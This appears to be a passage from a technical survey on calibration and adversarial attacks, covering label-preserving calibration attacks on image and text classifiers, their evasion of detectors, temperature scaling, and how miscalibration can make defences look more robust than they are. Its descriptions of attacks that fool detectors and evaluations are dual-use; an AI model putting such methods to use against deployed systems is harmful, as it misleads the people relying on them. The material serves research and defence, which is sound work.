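| Inputs | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.87 | 0.70 | −0.17 |
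| Attacked, usual limit | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| Attacked, larger limit | 0.40 | 0.57 | +0.17 |

The usual attack lowers accuracy by 27 points and confidence by eight, which almost cancels the model's initial underconfidence. The larger attack makes the model as overconfident as it was underconfident on clean inputs. An attack can do harm and still leave a small signed gap. The model in the middle row makes about three times as many mistakes as it does on clean inputs.

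In Grabinski and colleagues' results, the average ECE of defended CIFAR-100 models fell from 0.30 on clean images to 0.23 under PGD, while that of defended CIFAR-10 models rose from 0.19 to 0.27. Models within each group varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.18, so neither average is enough to predict how an attack will change ECE for a particular defence.

### Attacks that keep the predicted class

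A label-preserving attack changes a model's confidence but not its predicted class. Accuracy stays the same, so an attacker can make the model either overconfident or underconfident. Galil and El-Yaniv described such an attack in 2021, which moves correctly classified inputs closer to the decision boundary and misclassified ones further from it.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four types:

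- The underconfidence attack lowers the confidence of every prediction, so that correct answers look doubtful.
- The overconfidence attack raises the confidence of every prediction, so that mistakes look certain.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, which requires knowing the true labels.
- The random confidence attack moves each prediction towards a randomly chosen confidence, which leaves the reported number with little meaning.

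The paper's experiments used a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects), and a dataset of German traffic signs. The results below are for attackers who can only query the model. The signed gaps are calculated from the paper's mean confidence and accuracy.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Clean signed gap | Clean ECE | ECE, overconfidence attack | ECE, underconfidence attack | ECE, maximum miscalibration |
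|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | +0.035 | 0.052 | 0.124 | 0.540 | 0.606 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2% | +0.008 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.396 | 0.419 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | −0.030 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.361 | 0.397 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | −0.025 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | −0.053 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 0.616 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | −0.136 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.426 | 0.415 |

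The overconfidence attack lowered the ECE only in the four of six cases where the model was underconfident to begin with, because it corrected part of the existing error. The ViT on Caltech-101 was still underconfident afterwards, with a mean confidence of 0.881. The attack can do harm even when it lowers the ECE, because it can raise confidence in wrong answers as well as correct ones.

Underconfidence attacks did much more damage than overconfidence attacks because the models were so accurate that their confidence could exceed their accuracy only slightly. Obadinma and colleagues expect overconfidence attacks to do more harm to less accurate models.

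Underconfidence is also easier to produce. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images on which a model had about 90% confidence and tried to raise or lower that confidence by ten percentage points. Lowering it took an average of nine queries for the ResNet and 20 for the ViT, while raising it took 37 and 884. The shape of softmax explains part of the difference. With two classes, a confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the logits. Lowering the confidence to 0.80 requires reducing that gap by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 requires increasing the gap by 2.4.

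The maximum miscalibration attack produces both underconfidence and overconfidence. On the ResNet for CIFAR-100, mean confidence after the attack was 0.502 and accuracy was 0.881, a signed gap of −0.379. Underconfidence contributed about 0.49 of the ECE of 0.606, and overconfidence about 0.11. Overconfidence could contribute little more than this, because only 12% of the predictions are wrong.

These attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones. The detector SpectralDefense separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 1.00. On the label-preserving versions, its AUC fell to 0.71 for underconfidence and 0.52 for overconfidence, which is close to guessing. It did better against PGD attacks with full access to the model, with AUCs of 0.75 for underconfidence and 0.94 for overconfidence.

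An attack that preserves one model's predictions may change another's. Obadinma and colleagues used PGD to make underconfidence attacks against the ViT, then gave the attacked images to an ensemble that averaged the ViT with the ResNet. The ensemble's mean confidence was 0.637 and its ECE was 0.048. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so the ensemble's accuracy must have been between 0.59 and 0.69. The same reasoning puts its accuracy before the attack at 0.89 or higher. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by at least 20 points, even though the ECE after it was low.

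### The upper limit on calibration error

Obadinma and colleagues prove that when a model with K classes has accuracy q, the maximum miscalibration attack can't raise its ECE above

$$1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

The limit follows from two facts. Within a bin, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence can't exceed the average distance between each prediction's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and its confidence. Averaging over all bins gives

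$$\text{ECE} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\text{outcome}_i - \text{confidence}_i\right|$$

Softmax also limits each distance. A correct prediction has a confidence of at least 1/K, so its distance is at most 1 − 1/K. A wrong prediction has a confidence of at most 1, so its distance is at most 1. Since a share q of the predictions is correct,

$$\text{ECE} \le q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

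An attacker would approach the limit by pushing every correct prediction close to 1/K and every wrong one close to 1. The two groups would fall into separate bins, so their errors would not cancel. With ten classes and 95% accuracy, the limit is 0.905, slightly above the 0.85 for a purely underconfident model.

For the ResNet on CIFAR-100 the limit is 0.99, well above the 0.606 that the attack reached. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of attack steps they allowed. The result also depends on how much the attacker may change the image. In their tests the ECE rose steeply as they allowed larger changes, then levelled off. They describe the attacks as highly successful when changes were limited to 0.05 or even less. That is about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the usual limit in CIFAR-10 tests is 8.

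Larger models weren't reliably safer. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised the ECE to 0.53 for ResNet-18, 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.54 for ResNet-152. It needed more queries as the models grew, averaging 53, 73 and 81 respectively.

### Defences against label-preserving attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences and calibration methods against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-100, all for ResNet-50 except the last row.

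| Method | Accuracy | Clean ECE | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training with label-preserving attacks | 84% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 88% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three RobustBench models (WideResNet) | 62% to 69% | 0.137 to 0.190 | 0.209 to 0.248 |

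Methods that only improve calibration on clean inputs gave little or no protection. Temperature scaling lowered the clean ECE by about a third, but the ECE after the attack was slightly higher than without scaling. Two training methods, DCA and SAM, also had an ECE of about 0.60 after the attack.

Obadinma and colleagues designed a defence that trains the model on label-preserving attacks. It protected the ResNet less than ordinary adversarial training did, but it also reduced accuracy less. Ordinary adversarial training worked better on traffic signs, where the ECE after the attack was 0.160, compared with 0.419 for the undefended ResNet, and accuracy was only one point lower.

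AAA, short for "adversarial attack against attackers", adjusts the model's output scores to mislead attackers who rely on queries. It is designed for that setting, so its low ECE here is weak evidence of how well calibrated the model would be against attackers who can see its parameters.

Compression scaling, also proposed by Obadinma and colleagues, moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range. It had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of their six comparisons across models and data sets. It relies on the model being accurate enough that most low-confidence answers under attack are correct. That assumption holds here, since most of the damage to the ResNet was underconfidence. But the method also raises confidence on wrong answers. If an attack changed the predicted classes instead, most low-confidence answers could be wrong, and compression scaling would make the overconfidence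 worse.

The ECEs of the three RobustBench models changed least, rising by 0.02 to 0.11. After the attack, two of the models scored slightly better than compression scaling. Obadinma and colleagues still consider them unsuitable where calibration matters, because they are badly calibrated before any attack. Adversarial training doesn't always leave a model so badly calibrated on clean inputs, since the ResNet with ordinary adversarial training had a clean ECE of only 0.035.

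### Certified bounds on calibration error

As with robust accuracy, testing can't rule out a stronger attack. Certification instead proves that no attack within the limit can raise the calibration error above a certain value.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) certify the confidence of a smoothed classifier, which combines a network's predictions on many noisy copies of each input. They prove a lower bound on this confidence under any change to the input up to a given size. Emde, Pinto and colleagues extended this approach in *Certified calibration* (2023) to worst-case bounds on the calibration error.

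The inequality behind the 1 − q/K limit shows how a guarantee about confidence leads to one about calibration. Suppose a ten-class model is right on 90% of its inputs. For every input, a certificate guarantees that no allowed change can alter the predicted class or move the confidence outside the range from 0.70 to 0.95. A correct prediction is then at most 0.30 from its outcome, and a wrong one at most 0.95, so

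$$\text{ECE} \le 0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.365$$

Without the guarantee on confidence, the limit would be 0.91. The bound of 0.365 is loose because it doesn't account for errors cancelling within a bin. For a calibrated model whose confidence was always 0.90, the same calculation would still give 0.18.

Obadinma and colleagues applied Kumar and colleagues' method to images from their underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. The certified lower bounds on confidence were about the same as for the original images, but the attacks affected the smoothed classifier's accuracy. Obadinma and colleagues argue that other defences are still needed, because certification methods are limited in efficiency and accuracy.

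## What rescaling the confidence repairs and what it can hide

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for miscalibrated confidence, divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2 turns the logits into 1 and 0, which gives 0.73, and a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 4 and 0, which gives 0.98. With K classes, very high temperatures bring the confidence close to 1/K and very low ones close to 1. An overconfident model therefore needs a temperature above 1, and an underconfident model one below 1.

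Rescaling the confidence does not change the predicted class or the accuracy on a fixed set of inputs, as with the doubled and halved logits in the first section.

### Fitting the temperature

*LiST* (2026), by Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, describes the standard procedure. The evaluator runs the network on labelled examples held out from training and chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on them. The examples have to be held out because a large network's high confidence would look justified on its training data.

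Suppose a two-class model gives every held-out input logits of 2 and 0, and its prediction is right 73% of the time.

| Temperature | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The log loss is lowest at a temperature of 2, where the confidence matches the accuracy. On real data the logits differ from input to input, so the fitted temperature is a compromise. Corrections with more parameters, such as a separate scale for each class, can fit more closely, but Chiron and colleagues warn that they are also more likely to overfit the held-out examples.

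The temperature with the lowest log loss doesn't always give the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with log loss from 2.15% to 0.93%, but when the network was trained with the Brier score, scaling raised it from 0.92% to 1.88%. An evaluator should therefore check the result on data not used to fit the temperature.

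Rescaling also can't correct wrong predictions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model. Two of the detectors had false-alarm rates of 38% and 47% on harmless text. Temperature scaling, with a fitted temperature of about 2, roughly halved their ECE but left those rates unchanged. Both detectors raise an alarm when the probability of an attack is above 0.5, and temperature scaling can't move a two-class probability across 0.5.

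With two classes, temperature scaling also keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the model's ranking of them. With more classes, the order can change. For example, a four-class model might give one input logits of 1, 0, −10 and −10, and another 2, 0, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the model is more confident about the first input (0.73 against 0.71), but at 0.5 it is more confident about the second (0.95 against 0.88).

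### When the correction overshoots

Ao and colleagues applied temperature scaling to 30 combinations of model and data set, and the ECE fell in every one. They still concluded that it often overcorrects, because their combined class score frequently changed sign. The table below gives the plain signed gap for four of their ImageNet models, estimated as before from their class averages.

| Model | Signed gap before | Signed gap after | ECE after | ECE after class-by-class scaling |
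|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | +0.018 | −0.004 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Swin | −0.086 | −0.001 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| DeiT | −0.064 | +0.015 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| ConvMixer | −0.164 | −0.022 | 0.089 | 0.008 |

After scaling, ViT's signed gap was only −0.004, even though its combined score went from +0.393 to −0.353. Most of that apparent overshoot comes from the way the score weights classes. DeiT did overshoot, going from underconfident by 0.064 to overconfident by 0.015, but this is still a large improvement.

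Ao and colleagues also point to the share of underconfident classes, which rose from 5% to 61% for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. This is weak evidence of overcorrection, because the gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel out across classes in a model that is calibrated on average. If some classes are overconfident, others have to be underconfident.

After scaling, ConvMixer's signed gap was small, but its ECE was still 0.089. Underconfidence contributed about 0.06 of that and overconfidence about 0.03. A single temperature can't do much to correct errors in both directions.

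Temperature scaling lowered EfficientNet's ECE only from 14.5% to 14.4%, and the model stayed underconfident. A low enough temperature can raise mean confidence to any level up to 1, so a failure in the fitting is a more likely cause than a limit of the method.

The class-by-class variant gives each class k its own temperature:

$$T_k = T \, (1 + \gamma s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the class's miscalibration score, scaled by the largest one, and γ is a number between −1 and 1 that Ao and colleagues tuned in steps of 0.001. A positive γ gives underconfident classes a lower temperature than overconfident ones. The variant had a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling in 28 of the 30 combinations and matched it in the other two. It reduced EfficientNet's ECE to 1.4%.

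Separate temperatures can change the predicted class, however, because they divide the logits by different numbers. Logits of 2.0 and 1.9, divided by 1.2 and 1.0, become 1.67 and 1.9, so the prediction switches from the first class to the second. Ao and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same, although in one of their comparisons it moved from 64.8% to 64.9%. The class scores are also noisy. Fitting on half of the 50,000 ImageNet test images leaves about 25 per class, and at 80% accuracy, the standard error of a class's accuracy is then 0.08.

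### One temperature for clean and attacked inputs

A temperature fitted on clean inputs can make calibration worse on attacked ones. Suppose a defended ten-class model assigns a confidence of 0.70 to its prediction on every input and is right 90% of the time on clean inputs and 50% of the time under attack. It is underconfident by 0.20 on clean inputs and overconfident by 0.20 on attacked ones. The table shows the effect of fitting the temperature on different data, assuming the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally.

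| Data used for fitting | Temperature | Confidence | Clean gap | Attacked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1 | 0.70 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Clean inputs | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Attacked inputs | 1.39 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 1 | 0.70 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Fitting the rescaling on clean inputs removes the gap between confidence and accuracy on those inputs but doubles it on attacked ones. Fitting on an equal mixture of the two leaves the model unchanged, because its confidence is already 0.70 and it classifies 70% of the mixture correctly. Its ECE on the pooled data is therefore zero, although it is miscalibrated on both kinds of input.

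If a fraction s of the inputs is attacked, the best single confidence is 0.9 − 0.4s. With 1% attacked, it is 0.896, close to the 0.9 for clean inputs alone. The right temperature therefore depends on how often attacks will happen, which the evaluator rarely knows and the attacker can change.

Hekler and colleagues found the same conflict in real models, though with degraded photographs instead of attacks. On ordinary ImageNet images, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the underconfident ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, which was also underconfident, it raised the ECE on badly degraded images, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of degradation and by 0.034 at the highest. The correction removed the underconfidence that had partly offset EVA's lower accuracy on those images.

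Rescaling improved the calibration of the older ResNet and vision transformer on both of the shifted photograph collections in the study. Models like these are overconfident on ordinary images and more so on difficult ones, so lowering their confidence helps with both. A single temperature can work on two kinds of input if the model is overconfident on both or underconfident on both, but if it is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other, correcting one makes the other worse.

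Some defended models are overconfident on clean inputs, and for them the conflict may not arise. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a defended model needs its confidence raised. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) fitted temperatures on clean images and found that every CIFAR-10 model it tested, including the adversarially trained ones, needed a temperature above 1, mostly between 1.2 and 1.5. One form of adversarial training raised the clean ECE only from 2.9% to 4.0% and lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 16.6% to 9.9%.

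### Fitting on altered inputs

The closest evidence on fitting with mixed data comes from random noise, which is milder than an attack designed to cause mistakes. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) added Gaussian noise of varying strength to the held-out images before fitting several kinds of correction. For every network design it tested, this gave better calibration on shifted data than fitting on unaltered images.

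That result doesn't remove the conflict in the example, because a correction based only on the model's output must treat two inputs with identical outputs the same way. Such a correction can help if altered inputs tend to produce different outputs, such as lower confidence. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly finds that the best correction for hard data differs from the best one for easy data, so a correction learned on easy held-out examples can fail on a harder test set. Its adaptive method improved three existing corrections on common tests of shifted data.

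Another approach is to choose a temperature for each input, as *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* does. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing motion blur, the method's calibration error was consistently lower than that of ordinary temperature scaling, but it still grew as the blur became stronger.

None of these results shows how a correction would hold up against someone trying to defeat it. An attacker can run a new attack after the evaluator has fitted the temperature, and can aim it at the confidence itself. Temperature scaling gave no protection against attacks of this kind in Obadinma and colleagues' tests.

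### How extreme confidence imitates robustness

Rescaling can also change a model's measured robust accuracy, even though it doesn't change the model's prediction on any input. Many attacks use the model's probabilities to search for input changes that cause errors. If rescaling makes those probabilities barely move, the search can fail, and the model looks more robust than it is.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on text classifiers, mainly DeBERTa, a language model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They made one version extremely overconfident with a very low temperature and another extremely underconfident with a very high one. All versions had the same weights and correctly labelled 89% of unaltered reviews.

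They then ran four standard attacks. PWWS, TextFooler and BAE replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Version | Mean confidence, clean | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 20.4% | 17.8% | 31.4% | 20.1% |
| Confidence raised | 99.98% | 59.3% | 54.4% | 37.7% | 65.6% |
| Confidence lowered | 50.00% | 25.2% | 21.0% | 31.2% | 32.2% |

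Raising the confidence almost tripled the measured accuracy under PWWS, but the model was no harder to fool. An attacker who can read the logits can fit a new temperature on labelled examples, attack a rescaled copy of the model, and submit the resulting texts to the original. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, because both predict the same class. After this recalibration, accuracy under PWWS fell by 38.8 points to 20.5%, almost exactly its level before the confidence was raised.

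Ordinary recalibration failed on the underconfident version, where accuracy under the PWWS attack went from 25.2% to 27.6%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the fitting worked poorly because the temperature had to lie in the narrow range between 0 and 1. The log loss is also nearly flat when every probability is close to 0.5, so a gradient-based search makes little progress. They had more success searching directly for the temperature at which an attack lowered accuracy the most. The temperature they chose, using the DeepWordBug attack on separate reviews, lowered accuracy under PWWS to 20.9%.

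### Why the attacks lost their way

PWWS and TextFooler rank the words in a text by how much each one affects the model's output, then try to replace the influential ones. Raina and colleagues compared the original model's rankings with those of its overconfident version. If extreme confidence had no effect on the rankings, their correlation would be 1. It averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, so the attacks were often changing the wrong words.

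Rounding probably explains much of the disagreement. In exact arithmetic, rescaling a two-class model would shrink each word's effect on the probability, but the same single-word change would still lower it most. But computers store probabilities with limited precision, so small differences disappear when all the probabilities are extremely close to 1. Croce and Hein had found a similar failure in image models, where the gradients rounded to zero.

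The effect also appeared in two other language networks and on another data set. Under PWWS, raising the confidence increased measured accuracy from 21.2% to 58.7% for RoBERTa and from 21.2% to 53.3% for BERT. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, raising the confidence increased DeBERTa's measured accuracy from 42.3% to 88.2%. Lowering it increased accuracy to 70.8%, so underconfidence can also hide a good deal of weakness.

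### False robustness by accident

A developer can produce the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues found that DDi-AT, a recent form of adversarial training, pushed DeBERTa's confidence close to its maximum on every answer. They traced this to gradient normalisation, a step that fixes the size of each training update. Adding that step to other training methods had the same result.

| Training method | Accuracy under PWWS | After recalibration |
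|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| Adversarial (PGD), with gradient normalisation | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD), without it | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) gave a real gain of about six points over the original model's 20.4%. Gradient normalisation appeared to add another 38 points, but that entire gain disappeared after recalibration, so someone comparing only the first column would have chosen the wrong method.

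Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation, with ordinary recalibration as the minimum. The direct search catches more but takes much longer. An outside attacker using it on a commercial service would also have to send many similar queries, which the operator might notice. Since any successful attack proves a weakness, an evaluator who tests several temperatures should report the lowest accuracy found.

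Other checks can miss the problem. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on PWWS texts prepared against the original model, its accuracy was 50.0%, far above the 23.1% measured after recalibration. They also tried Platt scaling, which has more adjustable parameters than temperature scaling. It raised the underconfident version's measured accuracy under PWWS from 25.2% to 72.7%, so a poorly fitted correction can itself make a model look more robust than it is.

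### Later support and limits

Random Logit Scaling, a defence for image classifiers from Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), deliberately rescales confidence to mislead attackers who rely on the reported scores. It multiplies the logits by a random factor before the model reports its probabilities, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it improved robustness to Square Attack by up to 80%.

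This protection depends on what the attacker can see. Dashtbani and colleagues state that it doesn't work against attacks that use only the predicted label, though those typically need thousands of queries instead of dozens. An attacker with the model's weights can skip the scaling. The defence makes some attacks harder, which is useful for a model behind a query service, but it doesn't reduce the number of inputs that would fool the model.

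Dashtbani and colleagues also weakened the case for AAA, the defence that adjusts the model's scores and so did well against label-preserving attacks. Their attack, which reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, raised the success rate against AAA by more than 35%.

For some networks, a proof shows that rescaling leaves robustness unchanged. Chiron and colleagues study networks with a known limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the logits can change as the input changes. If the correct class leads the next one by a margin M, no change to the input with an ℓ2 size below

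$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the prediction. Dividing the logits by T divides both M and L by T, so the guaranteed distance is the same at every temperature. A guarantee of this kind isn't open to the illusion that Raina and colleagues found, because it doesn't depend on an attack's search.

Tightening the limit L during training does make a network more robust, but less accurate. A strict limit can also force underconfidence, because the network can't change its probabilities sharply between nearby inputs. Chiron and colleagues found that a network with L = 1 was underconfident and needed a temperature of about 0.54. Their training method refits the temperature after each pass through the data and divides L by it, which tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and relaxes it if the network is underconfident. Training settles where the best temperature is 1, so the finished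 network needs no rescaling.

Raina and colleagues also found temperature useful in training. A training temperature of 200 brings the probabilities closer together, and the network learns logits that are further apart to compensate. Combined with gradient normalisation, this raised accuracy under PWWS from 21.4% to 31.5%, measured after recalibration, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by one point. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that the training temperature can also greatly affect image classifiers, but gives no procedure for choosing it. Large logits produce extreme confidence when the model runs at a temperature of 1, so an evaluator has to recalibrate such a model before attacking it to measure its real robustness.

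## Judging a defence whose calibration and accuracy disagree

A defence can have no calibration error and still be useless. The first section described a classifier that always predicts the same class out of ten equally common ones, with a confidence of 0.10, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and its accuracy is 10%. No attack can change its answer or confidence, so its accuracy and ECE stay the same on attacked inputs. It would look better than any real defence if judged by calibration error or by how much accuracy it loses under attack.

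Real models can come close to this. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, tested several defended versions of CLIP on 16 data sets. In one of these, PCAM, the task is to tell whether a patch of tissue contains tumour cells, and about half of the patches do. A version defended with a method called TGA-ZSR was right on 49.9% of clean patches and 48.0% under AutoAttack. The attack lowered its accuracy by only two points, but guessing would have done as well. When trained against stronger attacks, three defences each scored exactly 50.02% on clean patches, which suggests that they gave nearly every patch the same answer.

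### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score summed over all ten classes shows how poor the constant classifier is, giving it 0.90, where lower is better. A calibrated model that is right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.90 and the rest of the probability split evenly, scores 0.19.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. For one class, put all inputs that receive the same probability into a group. Let $p_b$ be the probability stated in group b, $o_b$ the share of the group that belongs to the class, $n_b$ the size of the group, $n$ the total number of inputs, and $\bar{o}$ the class's share of the whole test set. Then

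$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(p_b - o_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(o_b - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The first term is the calibration error, in squared form. The second is resolution, which grows as the model sorts inputs into groups where the class is much more or much less common than average. The third is the base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the test set. Adding up each term over the ten classes gives:

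| | Constant classifier | Calibrated model, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.71 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, and the constant classifier fails only on resolution.

The simpler Brier score, which measures confidence only against whether the prediction was right, doesn't detect this failure. It gives both models 0.09, because 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. In that version the base rate is the model's own accuracy, so the uncertainty term differs between models, and the score works better for comparing models of equal accuracy. The model in the second section that was always right on half its inputs and 80% right on the rest scored 0.08 when its confidence separated the two halves and 0.09 when it didn't, and the difference of 0.01 is resolution.

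An evaluator can also use the split to tell which faults are repairable. Rescaling the confidences can bring the calibration term close to zero, but in a two-class model it leaves resolution unchanged, because inputs that had the same confidence before rescaling still have the same confidence afterwards. A badly calibrated model with high resolution is therefore a better starting point than a well calibrated one with low resolution.

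### Accepting only the most confident answers

The AUC, which many papers call AUROC, sums up a model's ranking ability in one number. A risk–coverage curve gives more detail. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.

Suppose two models each make ten predictions and get eight right. If we rank each model's predictions from most to least confident, model A's mistakes are eighth and tenth, and model B's are second and ninth.

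| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

There are 16 ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one. Model A gives the correct prediction higher confidence in 15 of these pairs, so its AUC is 0.94. Model B does so in eight, so its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

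Halving every confidence would change neither the AUC nor the risk-coverage curve, so neither measures calibration. The AUC also doesn't measure accuracy. A 99% accurate model with an AUC of 0.5 has a risk of about 1% at any coverage, while a 60% accurate model with an AUC of 0.9 may have to reject most of its inputs to reach the same risk. The curve reflects both accuracy and how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors, so a user can read off the risk at the coverage the job requires.

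Ranking can also collapse in a model with otherwise ordinary scores. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 800 CIFAR-100 images from similar-looking classes that the models had never learned. They checked whether six defended models were less certain about the unfamiliar images, then attacked those images to make the models more certain. For five models, the AUC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, meaning the model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones. This failure was not apparent from the sixth model's clean accuracy of 93.7% or robust accuracy of 63.9%.

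### Three defended models

Three of the CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues tested show how accuracy and calibration can lead to different choices. Each model is named after its paper's first author.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Signed gap, clean | Signed gap, overconfidence attack | Signed gap, underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 88.7% | 66.1% | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.17 |
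| Peng | 93.3% | 71.1% | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Kang | 93.7% | 64.2% | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

The Gowal model is much better calibrated than the Peng model on clean images. But the Peng model misclassifies about 7 in 100 clean images and 29 in 100 attacked images, compared with 11 and 34 for the Gowal model. With some labelled images, an evaluator can fit a temperature that removes much of the Peng model's underconfidence, but no temperature will correct the Gowal model's extra mistakes.

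A rough calculation shows how much refitting could change the comparison. If each model gave every clean image its mean confidence, about 0.80 for Gowal and 0.66 for Peng, the simpler Brier score would be 0.108 for Gowal and 0.136 for Peng. Refitting each model's confidence to match its accuracy would lower the scores to 0.100 for Gowal and 0.063 for Peng. Where refitting is possible, the Peng model is the better choice unless its confidence ranks its predictions badly. Ledda and colleagues don't report how well either model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on clean images, so the next step is to check a risk–coverage curve.

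Refitting on clean images also raises confidence under attack, which can make a model overconfident. If an attack changed the predicted classes but did not change mean confidence, the refitted Peng model would be overconfident by 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the Gowal model as published. Without refitting, the Peng model would be underconfident by 0.05. A user who expects frequent attacks might therefore choose not to refit it.

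The Gowal model is the better choice when most inputs are clean and nobody can refit the confidence or move the review threshold. Suppose a device sends every prediction with confidence below 0.70 to a person, and its owner can't change that threshold. The Peng model's mean confidence is below 0.70, so the device would send many of its correct answers for review.

Ledda and colleagues also measured how far an attacker could move the entropy of each model's predictions, which is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. The average distance between the lowest and highest entropy an attack could produce was 0.56 for the Gowal model, 0.37 for the Peng model and 0.15 for the Kang model. The Peng model seems steadier than the Gowal model, but a temperature below 1 magnifies differences between logits, so an evaluator who refits its temperature should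 measure the distance again.

Ledda and colleagues mark only the Kang model's attack results as unreliable, although the model looks best on almost every measure. It computes its output by solving a differential equation, which can hide the gradients an attack needs. AutoAttack is also unreliable on it, and the Kang model's robust accuracy of 64.2% comes from a transfer attack, which uses images made to fool a different model. That figure is an upper bound and is already seven points below the Peng model's. An undefended network may be even more accurate on clean images, so it is a useful comparison for anyone attracted by the Kang model's clean results.

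### Reading the main combinations

The same reasoning applies to other mixed results.

| Reported result | What a reader may conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Low ECE, low accuracy | Confidence matches accuracy, as it does in the constant classifier. This isn't evidence of a useful model. | Accuracy compared with guessing, the Brier score over all classes, and AUC |
| High ECE, high accuracy | The predictions are good. Any ECE above the error rate must come from underconfidence. | ECE after refitting, and the risk–coverage curve |
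| Good accuracy and ECE on clean inputs only | The model may suit a setting without attackers. The defence hasn't worked against this attack. | The accuracy of an undefended model, and how often attacks are likely |
| Good ECE under attack only | Accuracy may have fallen until it met a low confidence. | Robust accuracy, the signed gap on clean inputs, and other attack limits |
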